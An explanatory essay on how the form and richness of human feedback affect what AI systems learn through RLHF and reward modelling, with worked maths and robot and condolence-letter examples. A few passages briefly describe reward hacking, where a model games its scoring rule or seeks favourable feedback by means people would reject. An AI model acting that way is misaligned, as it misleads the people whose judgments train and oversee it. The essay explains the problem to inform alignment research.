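# How the richness of human feedback shapes what AI systems learn from people

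## How machines learn what people want from feedback

People can tell an AI system what they want by reacting to what it does. They can choose between two answers, give a score, write a comment or pull a face. Any reaction the system can learn from is a *feedback signal*, and the form of the signal is its *modality*. Developers rely on these signals because much of what people want from a machine is hard to write down in advance but fairly easy to recognise.

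Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to draft a condolence letter to her neighbour Ruth, whose husband Tom has died. The draft is too cheerful. It opens by saying what a wonderful life Tom had and closes by looking forward to brighter days.

If the assistant also offers a quieter draft and she picks it, the system learns only that she preferred it to the cheerful one. This kind of feedback is a *comparison*. It doesn't record why she preferred the quiet draft or by how much, so a mild preference looks the same as horror at the cheerful draft, and the draft she picked may still be a poor letter. If she instead gives the cheerful draft 2 out of 5, the system receives a *rating*. This gives some indication of how bad the draft is, at least if the system knows how she uses the scale, since some people never give a 5. She could also write a *text critique*, such as "This reads like a birthday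 card. Mention Tom by name, and don't promise Ruth it will get easier." This identifies a fault, suggests two repairs and comes close to giving a reason.

Her wince is an *affective cue*, an expression of emotion that she did not mean as a message to the machine. The system registers it only if a camera is running and software is set up to detect winces. Even then, the wince could be about the letter or about Tom.

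These signals differ in *richness*, which is how far a signal can narrow down what the person wants if the learner reads it correctly. The critique narrows this down most, but it may not teach the assistant most about her values. The assistant could misread it, and what she wants may differ from what she values.

### From a signal to a change in behaviour

Feedback changes the system's *policy*, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For the assistant, the situation is the user's request and the action is the whole letter. A *reward function* gives each behaviour a number for how good it is, and *reinforcement learning* changes the policy by trial and error so that its actions collect more reward. Lambert's example is a thermostat that gets +1 whenever the room is within two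 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and learns to heat the room when it is cold.

Nobody knows how to write a good scoring rule for condolence letters. If a rule gave one point per consoling phrase, a system would learn to stuff its letters with them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses this kind of failure as reward hacking, where a system finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted.

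The woman could give a *demonstration* by writing the letter herself and letting the system imitate it. Kaufmann and colleagues list several drawbacks. Demonstrations generally do not determine which reward function the person has. They require someone who can do the task well, the system struggles to surpass that person, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Giving feedback is easier for her, because she only has to judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for learning reward functions partly on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. They concede that this assumption can fail, for instance on yes-or-no questions. It seems to hold for the letter, since many people who would struggle to write to Ruth can tell at a glance that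 the cheerful draft is wrong.

### RLHF step by step

The standard way to train a language model on such judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a model already trained on example answers to respond to requests, then follows these steps.

1. The model writes two outputs for the same request, here the cheerful letter and the quiet one.
2. A person chooses the better one.
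3. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that estimates the reward function. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write outputs that score highly on the reward model.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set this pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 requests to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

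Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which people actually make. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry formula. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model first scores the quiet letter 0.5 and the cheerful one 1.0. The gap is −0.5, so the predicted chance that the woman picks the quiet letter is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. She picks it, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is −ln(0.38), or about 0.97. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the choices in the dataset. Afterwards the scores might be 1.5 for the quiet letter and 0.3 for the cheerful one. The gap is now 1.2, which raises the predicted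 probability to 0.77 and lowers the penalty to 0.26.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a reward model fitted purely to comparisons has no natural zero and cannot show that both letters were dreadful. The formula also treats people as nearly infallible when the gap is large. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) corrected for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 0.77 above becomes 0.74, and the prediction never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

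The reward model only estimates what people prefer, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce outputs that score well without being what people want. To limit this, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Some later methods, notably Direct Preference Optimization from 2023, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs of outputs that people compared.

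### Skill, taste and value

One choice between two letters can teach an assistant a skill, a taste or a value. A *skill* is competence at a task that has a standard outside the person, such as spelling Tom's name correctly and fitting the letter on a page. A *taste* is a preference that is right for the user because it is hers. For example, she dislikes exclamation marks, though another user may love them. A *value* is something she holds important and that should guide the assistant in situations where nobody gave feedback. Here it might be that a grieving person should not have to put on a brave face for other people's comfort. An assistant that had learned this would apply it when writing a text message to Ruth next month, or when advising on whether to invite her to a party. *Value learning* means working out what a person wants or holds important in a form that carries over to new situations.

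Some of the clearest evidence that machines can learn from human feedback comes from teaching them skills. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes giving feedback to an agent as it played a bowling video game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. But the game's score provided a way to measure the agents' performance, and they were tested on the same game they had trained on.

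Christiano and colleagues explain that they could measure an agent's performance only when the task had a known reward function, which they hid from the agent. For other tasks, they had to judge the agent by watching videos of it. Values also have no known reward function, and judging whether an agent has learned them would require videos of situations that have not arisen yet.

A more basic problem is that many rules fit the same feedback. The woman's choice of the quiet letter fits "no cheerfulness in letters about death", but also "shorter is better", "this user likes a plain style" and "do not hurry the bereaved". An assistant could write flawless condolence letters by following any of these rules, but they would lead to different funeral speeches for a man who asked for jokes. More choices help if they vary in the right ways, but each one adds little information. Kaufmann and colleagues,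 citing 2023 work by Tien and colleagues, note that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to relying on incidental features and so learning the wrong reward function.

Lambert's account of current practice covers skill and taste fairly well. Training on preferences mostly teaches style and subtle likings, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the correctness of an answer can be checked automatically, builds abilities such as mathematics. Values are harder to place in this account. Lambert does credit RLHF with early success at making models harmless as well as helpful across varied datasets, and with generalising across domains far better than training on example answers. This is evidence that models learn something broader than a narrow habit, but it doesn't show which of the competing rules they learn.

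### From button presses to written critiques

The earliest feedback signals carried very little information. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, describe earlier work on robot dogs that learned tricks through clicker training, and on Cobot, a software agent that learned from users' rewards in the online text world LambdaMOO. Their own system learned Tetris from a human trainer at a keyboard. Under the instructions published with Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trainers were to press "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, pressing several times for emphasis.

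The agent in the 2008 paper learned quickly, clearing about 66 lines on average by its third game, while the self-taught programs in the same comparison had cleared five or none. It then stopped improving, whereas one of those programs cleared more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone also noticed that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same key press means something different in game ten than in game one.

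In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used comparisons as feedback. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to compare them. In some domains, people found this easier than assigning absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Because a reward model supplied the feedback most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous.

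*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the button in the button-press framework with the trainer's facial expressions, so a wince works something like pressing "n" for negative feedback.

Knox and Stone had already acknowledged in 2008 that advice carries more information than approval, but giving advice took the trainer more effort, and many systems of the day could take it only in a scripting or programming language. Language models removed the second obstacle. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges the resulting training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from methods that keep the full critique to methods that reduce a judgment to one number. Depending on the method, the woman's two sentences might reach the policy intact or as something no more informative than her choice between drafts.

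Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly uses full-text feedback. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that makes free-form critiques a primary input to training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a procedure in which a model revises its answer once after an outside critique and once after its own, and both revisions count towards the reward. However, many of the critiques in this literature come from other models or software tools, so human feedback accounts for only part of the growth in critique training.

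### Why infants are a useful comparison

Infants pick up norms before they understand much language, and the signals available to them include faces and tones of voice. They are therefore a natural check on the idea that only feedback in words can teach anything like a value. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, found that 11-month-olds already connect acting like the group with the group's approval, though the effect appeared in the infants' pupils and not in how long they looked. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* reviews observations of family conflicts, which suggest that 16-month-olds can anticipate which actions their mothers forbid.

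By age three, according to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, children treat norms against harming or stealing as applying more widely than conventions such as how to play a game. This is close to distinguishing values from local customs. Three-year-olds also know a good deal of language, so facial expressions and tone of voice cannot fully explain this ability.

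Researchers can also read too much into what toddlers do. When small children protest at a puppet that performs an action the "wrong" way, many psychologists infer that the children have grasped a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, that the children dislike the unfamiliar action and have learned through reinforcement that saying "No!" changes what others do. The paper proposes testing this by making the right and wrong actions equally familiar and seeing whether the children still object.

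## What makes one feedback signal richer than another

The woman's written critique of the condolence letter gave the assistant more information about what she wanted than her choice between two drafts did. To measure the difference, imagine that the assistant keeps a list of everything she might want and crosses items off as she reacts. Her choice of the quiet draft left both "shorter is better" and "do not hurry the bereaved" on the list, while the critique made the second much more likely than the first. A signal's richness is how much of such a list the learner can cross off when it interprets the signal correctly.

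So how rich a signal is depends on which list of possibilities we use it to narrow down. A page of notes on the letter's punctuation would let us cross off many possibilities about her tastes but almost none about her values.

### Length, number, accuracy and ease

A longer signal isn't necessarily richer. The four-word comment "Mention Tom by name" rules out more possibilities about what a person wants than the sixteen-word "I have read both of them and the second one is the one I would pick", which rules out only what a click would. Richness is also a property of a single signal, so enough poor signals together can hold more information than one rich one. RLHF relies on this by using tens of thousands of comparisons.

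A signal's richness is different from its accuracy and from how easy it is to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies seven qualities of good feedback. One of them, informativeness, is the amount of information a signal provides about how to update the model, which is close to richness as defined here. The paper distinguishes informativeness from precision (whether a person gives the same answer twice), unbiasedness (whether her errors lean in one direction), ease (how much time and thought the signal takes) and expressiveness (whether she can get across what she means). A comment box, for example, may let a user express herself fully but give the learner little information.

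Some of these qualities probably conflict. Metz and colleagues suggest that people answer more consistently when they have fewer options, because the options are then more distinct. They expect comparisons to be the most consistent kind of feedback and demonstrations to be fairly inconsistent, since a demonstrator has to pick one course of action out of a vast number. These are expectations, not measurements, but if they are right, the large set of options that makes a signal rich also makes it harder to give accurately.

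Ease matters because human time is limited. If a comparison takes five seconds, as the slower ones did for Christiano and colleagues, a critique that takes a minute to write is worth the time only if the system learns more from it than from twelve comparisons.

### Feedback as a choice

Comparing a click with a sentence or a press of an off switch requires a common scale. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one by treating each as a choice the person made, often without thinking of it as a choice. The learner then needs to know the *choice set*, which is everything the person could have done, including doing nothing, and the *grounding function*, which translates each option into behaviour by the robot. A reward function scores only behaviour, so the sentence "Avoid the rug" has to be translated into the routes that avoid the rug before it can be scored.

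| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two routes on the screen | Each route stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | Each route stands for itself |
| Sentence | Every instruction the person might have given | All routes that fit the instruction, equally likely |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Pressing: the robot stays where it is. Doing nothing: the robot finishes its planned route |

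A simple robot would treat a press of its off switch as a command to stop, and learn nothing for next time. A robot using this method also considers that the person could have let it continue, so it infers that the person preferred stopping to the rest of the planned route.

The next ingredient is a model of how people choose. Write *C* for the choice set, ψ(c) for the behaviour that option c stands for, and r for a reward function. Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing c is

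$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

When an option stands for several possible behaviours, as a sentence does, the formula uses their average reward. β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows large she almost always picks the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models for language models. Jeon and colleagues justify the general formula by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough and fall short of the best by some average amount. Of the models that fit this assumption, the formula makes the fewest further assumptions.

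The learner then works backwards from the choice to the reward function with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Each candidate reward function starts with a probability P(r). The learner multiplies P(r) by the probability that the person would make the observed choice if r were their reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If several signals each depend only on what the person wants, the learner multiplies by the probability of each in turn, even if the signals are a mixture of clicks, sentences and demonstrations.

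People can give feedback without meaning to communicate. If a carpet lies across the shortest path through a house but has no footprints on it, a robot can infer that the residents have been walking around it. The type of feedback a person chooses can also carry information, since an owner who switches the robot off has decided that a gentler correction would not be enough.

### A robot, a rug and eight reward functions

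A cut-down version of an example from Jeon and colleagues makes it possible to count. A robot has to cross a room. It can go over a rug or round it, drive through a patch of dirt or avoid it, and reach its goal or stop short, which makes eight kinds of route. The owner's reward function is

$$r = w_{rug}x_{rug} + w_{dirt}x_{dirt} + w_{goal}x_{goal}$$

where each x is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight w is either +1 or −1. That gives eight candidate reward functions, and the robot starts out treating them as equally likely. The owner in fact dislikes the rug crossing, dislikes the dirt and wants the goal reached, so the true weights are −1, −1 and +1. Assume for now that she never makes a mistake.

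The robot shows her two clean routes to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and she picks the second. The routes differ only in $x_{rug}$, so her choice means that $w_{rug}$ is −1, which leaves four of the eight candidates. Halving the number of equally likely candidates is one *bit* of information.

Suppose she demonstrates instead, steering the robot around the rug, clear of the dirt and up to the goal. She could have chosen seven other kinds of route, and this one is best only if the weights are −1, −1 and +1. The demonstration leaves only one candidate, so it provides three bits. Three comparisons can provide the same information if one isolates the rug, one the dirt and one the goal, but they provide only one bit in total if they all isolate the rug.

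In general, a choice among k options can provide at most log₂ k bits on average, which is one bit for two options and three for eight. A surprising answer to a comparison may rule out more than half the candidates, but only if the other answer would have ruled out fewer than half.

The off switch also has two options, but the robot learns something different from it. Suppose the robot is about to drive over the rug and through the dirt to the goal when she switches it off. The full trip would have earned $w_{rug} + w_{dirt} + w_{goal}$ and standing still earns 0, so at least two of the three weights must be −1. Four of the eight candidate reward functions fit, so the signal again provides one bit. But it doesn't determine any single weight, and $w_{goal}$ is −1 in three of the four remaining candidates. Although the robot has interpreted the signal correctly, it now gives a 75% probability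 to the false conclusion that she doesn't want it to reach the goal. The probability it gives to the true reward function has still doubled, from one in eight to one in four.

A sentence can convey as little information as a comparison or as much as a demonstration. "Avoid the rug" leaves four candidates if the owner's only alternative was "Cross the rug", while a full instruction covering the rug, the dirt and the goal leaves one. The robot can also learn from what she chose not to say. Standing still forever would satisfy "Avoid the rug", but an owner who disliked all three outcomes would have done better to say "Stay where you are". If she could have said that, the robot can rule out one more candidate. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the choice formula produces it without any additions.

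Real people make mistakes, which make their feedback less informative. With β = 1, the owner picks the route she prefers in the rug comparison only 73% of the time, and her answer provides about 0.16 bits instead of 1. Her demonstration falls from three bits to about 0.48, and the robot assigns a 39% probability to the true candidate after seeing it. The demonstration is still three times as informative as the comparison, but neither now rules out any candidate for certain.

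Demonstrations carry a further risk, because the robot has to guess the choice set. Suppose a suitcase blocks the way round the rug, so she steers the robot over the rug. If the robot assumes that all eight routes were open, it will conclude that she prefers routes that cross the rug. This can't happen in a comparison, because both options are on the screen. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which an implicit choice set lets the person search through far more options than anyone could show her, but the learner may get the set wrong.

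### When the learner misreads a sentence

Suppose the owner gives a full instruction, "Go round the rug, keep out of the dirt and get to the goal." If the robot reads this correctly, it gains three bits of information. But "go round" can also mean to move around inside a place, as a visitor goes round a museum. A robot that reads it this way will infer that the owner wants it to move around on the rug. It will rule out every candidate with $w_{rug}$ = −1, including the true one, and be left with a single candidate whose weights are +1, −1 and +1.

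The robot's uncertainty has fallen by three bits, exactly as much as if it had understood her. It has none left, so it has no reason to ask a question. Later feedback can't correct the mistake either, because Bayes' rule updates each candidate's probability by multiplying it, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

The robot can fix this by allowing for its own errors. If it leaves a 10% chance that it has the rug part backwards, the true candidate keeps a 10% probability. One comparison from a careful owner (β = 3) then raises that to about 69%.

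Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems a learner can face. One is ambiguity, where several reward functions fit what the person did. The other is misspecification, where the learner has the wrong model of how her behaviour relates to her reward function, and so may confidently draw a false conclusion. They cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about the person's choice set can in some cases be catastrophic, and experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of the person produced large errors in the inferred reward function and better models produced smaller ones.

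A richer signal reduces ambiguity but does not correct misspecification, and may make the consequences of misspecification worse. If the robot had misread the owner's answer to the single rug comparison, it would have been wrong about the rug but still unsure about the dirt and the goal, so it would have had some reason to keep asking.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Real reward functions are not limited to eight candidates, since weights can take any size and the function need not be a sum of three terms. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of feedback if enough of that feedback would eventually single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even when the data is unlimited and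 the learner's model of the person is correct.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it still leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations with random errors | Bonuses that cancel out along the way, and how reward divides among the chance outcomes of an action |
| The exact total reward of every full route | Bonuses that cancel out along the way |
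| Comparisons of parts of routes, with random errors | Nothing about steps that can actually happen |
| Comparisons of parts of routes, with no errors | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and where zero lies |

Adding a reward of +5 for entering the hall and −5 for leaving it changes the reward function but not which route is best, because the two cancel out. If an action leads to one of two results with equal probability, the demonstrations look the same whether the rewards for those results are 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. The kinds of data in the table also can't show the reward for anything the robot can never do.

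In the last two rows, the person who makes mistakes reveals more than the person who makes none, because under the choice formula people make more mistakes when two options are close. An owner who picks one route 73% of the time has revealed a gap of 1 (at β = 1), and one who picks it 95% of the time has revealed a gap of about 3. An owner who never errs always picks the better route in both cases, so her choices reveal only which route is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on mistakes following this exact pattern and on the learner seeing each pair many times.

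Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If every remaining reward function makes the same behaviour best, the robot can act on any of them. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to trade efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate reward functions and used three signals: a rough reward function written by the designer, an improved version of one movement, and one comparison. More than one candidate remained, but all the remaining candidates produced the right movement in both training environments and both test environments.

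Skalse and colleagues found that for most kinds of data the ambiguity is harmless in this sense, with two exceptions. One is error-free comparisons in an environment where chance plays a part. Suppose the owner ranks a fast, clean trip above a slow, clean trip, and ranks both above a fast trip that ends on the rug. A shortcut gives the robot an even chance of the best or the worst trip. The owner's ranking is consistent with the trips being worth 10, 9 and 0, in which case the shortcut averages 5 and the robot should take the slow route. It is also consistent with 10, 1 and 0, in which case the robot should take the shortcut.

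The other exception is a change of environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that a broad class of data, including demonstrations, places essentially no constraint on how much reward the learner will expect from an action in the new environment if the action's possible consequences are different there. The result assumes that reward can depend on what an action leads to, as well as on the action itself and where the robot took it.

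*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem for simpler reward functions that are weighted sums, like the owner's. If the training room has no dirt, no two routes through it differ in dirt, so $w_{dirt}$ could take any value without changing a single comparison, demonstration or press of the off switch. However much feedback the robot gets in that room, it can't learn $w_{dirt}$ until it sees a room with dirt. In 200 small random layouts, Larian and colleagues found that some tightly constrained the reward function and others barely constrained it.

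This is a problem for value learning, because ambiguity that is harmless while a robot stays in one room can matter a great deal once the situation changes. If the quiet condolence letters were also always the shorter ones, a system could not tell, even from unlimited choices between such drafts, whether the person was following "do not hurry the bereaved" or "shorter is better".

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of feedback reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't. But they note that, within one environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest that feedback from several environments could reduce ambiguity further.

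### Tests with simulated teachers

Results that assume unlimited data are of little help to a developer deciding what feedback to collect next. In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues had a learner request ten signals, choosing each time between a demonstration and a comparison based on which was expected to narrow the set of candidate reward functions more. Averaged over 50 different true reward functions, demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments.

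Larian and colleagues found a similar pattern with four kinds of feedback. With five signals of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections (in which the teacher improves the robot's route), and presses of the off switch. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at about fifteen signals. With unlimited signals, comparisons left a smaller range than demonstrations, and the off switch still left the largest.

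The reason for the reversal matters for learning people's values. A demonstration shows that the best route beats every alternative from the same starting point, which is a lot to learn at once, but it doesn't rank two bad routes against each other. An owner who always keeps the robot off the rug and gets it to the goal never shows whether she would mind a crossed rug more than a missed goal. Asking her to compare the two failures can reveal this directly, and the robot will need the answer when it can't avoid both.

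Larian and colleagues then tested how well the learned reward functions worked in environments the learner had not seen. They compared randomly selected feedback from the training environments with feedback chosen by an algorithm, which first picked the most revealing environments and then the most revealing signals within them. In a simple grid world, the algorithm produced perfect behaviour in the new environments with every kind of feedback, including the off switch, while random selection did much worse with every kind. In a second world, where the main danger was lava, randomly selected presses of the off switch taught more than randomly selected comparisons. The presses clustered just before the robot touched lava, whereas two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. So a less rich signal can teach more than a richer one if it comes from a more revealing situation,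 at least when the teacher makes no errors and already knows the true reward function, as this one did.

The broadest comparison comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" and comparisons between descriptions. They did this in ten environments, of which six involve a simulated body learning to move, one a robot arm and three driving. Each dataset held 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 descriptions, and they built five datasets per environment to average out chance variation.

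In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In others, such as a simulated swimmer and a four-legged "ant", every kind did much worse than training on the true reward function. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations beat them with the swimmer. The comparisons normally used in RLHF had no general advantage. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions held up better than those trained on ratings or comparisons.

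The software produced the descriptions by grouping similar moments of behaviour into clusters and attaching to each cluster the average of its true reward, so they were not sentences. Each description therefore came close to revealing part of the reward function directly, while each comparison gave one bit about up to 50 steps of behaviour. The study supports the idea that more informative signals train better agents when the signals are correct. It does not show whether a person could supply such signals, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them in practice would be difficult.

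Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for a simulated cheetah, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. In a smaller preliminary trial, every pair that left out corrections, the weakest kind in that trial, did better than either kind alone.

### The argument for richer feedback

The case for collecting critiques, tones of voice and facial expressions, and not just clicks, rests on an argument with four premises:

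1. Richer signals carry more information about a person's values.
2. People can give these signals accurately.
3. The learner reads them correctly.
4. Training on them instils the value, and not the pursuit of the signal.

If all four premises hold, richer feedback teaches values better than poorer feedback. This comparison requires the last three premises to hold about as well for rich signals as for poor ones. The extra information in critiques may easily make up for people giving them a little less accurately than clicks, but it may not make up for learners misreading critiques far more often.

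The first premise is nearly true by definition for whatever is on the learner's list, but a person's values may not be on it. Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep off the rug because it belonged to her grandmother. A demonstration can settle all three weights perfectly without teaching the robot why the rug matters, and the robot will be no more careful with her grandmother's teapot. A sentence can add a new item to the list, such as the rug's connection to her grandmother, which no comparison between routes would reveal. Counting bits does not capture this advantage of language.

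A less rich signal can provide more information than a richer one if the person gives it more accurately. In the rug example, an owner who compares routes carefully (β = 3) provides about 0.72 bits per comparison, while one who demonstrates carelessly (β = 1) provides about 0.48 bits per demonstration. Finding out whether people are that much more careless with richer signals requires data from real people, not simulated teachers.

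The third premise requires the learner to understand language, know what else the person could have done and what she was reacting to, and have a reasonable model of how people praise, blame and instruct. A wince at the condolence letter is a hard case on all these counts, because the person didn't choose it from a set of options.

The fourth premise, which is not part of the choice formula, is that the learner works out what the person wants and then acts on it, as Jeon and colleagues describe. A language model in RLHF is rewarded for outputs that score well, and it may learn to get favourable feedback by means the person would reject. Even if it doesn't, a good estimate of the reward function doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward function tracked the true one and how well the trained agent performed. Reward models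 for a simulated ant tracked the true reward closely, but the agents did poorly, while a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that were much less accurate.

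## What comparisons and ratings reveal about the strength of preferences

Suppose a user prefers one condolence letter to a second, and the second to a third. That is the *order* of her preferences. Their *strength* is how much better each letter is for her than the next. Comparisons (*ordinal* feedback) give only the order, while ratings (*cardinal* feedback) also give the strength if they work as intended.

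A system that can always produce a user's favourite option needs only the order of that user's preferences. A system also needs their strength when it has to take a risk, or do worse at one thing to do better at another.

### How the more valuable option can lose

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an evaluator who judges two types of action. She values type A at 1 every time. She recognises type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% she overlooks its merits and values it at 0. On average she values B at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times as much as A. Yet if she always picks whichever looks better, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

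A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when it gives A a 60% chance of winning. That fixes the gap between the two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A policy trained on this reward model will learn to produce A, which is worth 1 on average, even though B is worth 4. A model fitted to the evaluator's ratings would instead learn these averages. Her choices, and the scores the reward model learns from them, would be exactly the same if B's good cases were worth 1,000 instead of 10.

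The example depends on the evaluator being consistent. Suppose she makes mistakes in the pattern the formula assumes, with β = 1. She still picks B almost every time it looks worth 10, but when it looks worth 0 she picks A only 73% of the time. A's overall share of wins falls to 44%, so the reward model correctly ranks B higher, but by 0.25 instead of 3. If she is more careful (β = 2), A wins 53% of the time and the reward model gets the order wrong again.

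### Two users who agree on every comparison

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved more generally that any training method that receives only comparisons, however many, will fail to choose the best available model for some preferences.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model writes quiet condolence letters but untidy shopping lists, while the other writes tidy lists but cheerful condolence letters. Two users both prefer quiet letters to cheerful ones and tidy lists to untidy ones, so they give the same answer to every comparison. The first user cares more about the letters and would be better off with the first model, while the second cares more about the lists and would be better off with the second. Since their data are identical, a training method has to produce the same model for both users, even though it will be the worse model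 for one of them.

The proof assumes that no available model writes both quiet letters and tidy lists. If training could produce the best answer to every prompt, knowing the order of preference would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether real training involves such trade-offs by following 100 examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

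Whitfill and Slocum dispute the argument that reward models already infer the strength of preferences from how often people choose each option. They point out that almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and almost everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are nearly the same, although the second difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes these frequencies.

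The theorem covers comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But a single comparison could tell the two users apart if someone asked them which model they would rather have. So comparisons can reveal a trade-off if both sides of it appear in the same question. This matters for value learning because two people can both favour honesty and kindness, and differ only over what to say when the honest answer is unkind.

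### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution was to ask people for a price. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, picked the better one, and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. The labelers gave over 25,000 such judgments and reported that naming a price made each one take roughly 6–10% longer. The difference between a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message received a value of 6.34, while a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13.

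Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model in two ways on these judgments. One version learned from the choices alone, using DPO. The other learned to make the gap between its scores match the stated price. On judgments held back from training, the second version's squared error in predicting prices was 56% lower. Some improvement was to be expected, because the first version had never seen a price. But the result shows that the prices follow a pattern a model can learn, and that it doesn't learn this pattern from the choices alone.

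A smaller experiment tested the theorem's central point more directly. Labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose between the answers and put prices on them, then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the method that used prices favoured the right model 90% of the time, against 83% for choices alone. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, prices were right 92% of the time and choices 33%, counting ties as right for both. Choices alone usually identified the better model, but they did badly when the strength of preferences changed the result.

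The results of full training were more mixed. The two versions ranked the preferred answer higher about equally often, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its price, the version trained on prices led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on improvements in style, scoring 55.6% while the other version scored 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with GPT-4, it won 5.9% of contests and the other version won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results, which also depend on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With a weaker constraint, the version trained on prices led by 65% to 50% without weighting, and with a stronger one, both scored 34%.

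### Whether a price measures value

The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has already spent, so a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but much less so for comparing people, since a poor student may offer less than a rich one for advice that matters more to her. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by how widely those prices vary. This keeps labelers who offer large sums from dominating the data, but it also removes any real difference in how much labelers care overall. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by treating the data as a guide to one developer's preferences rather than a way to add up many people's.

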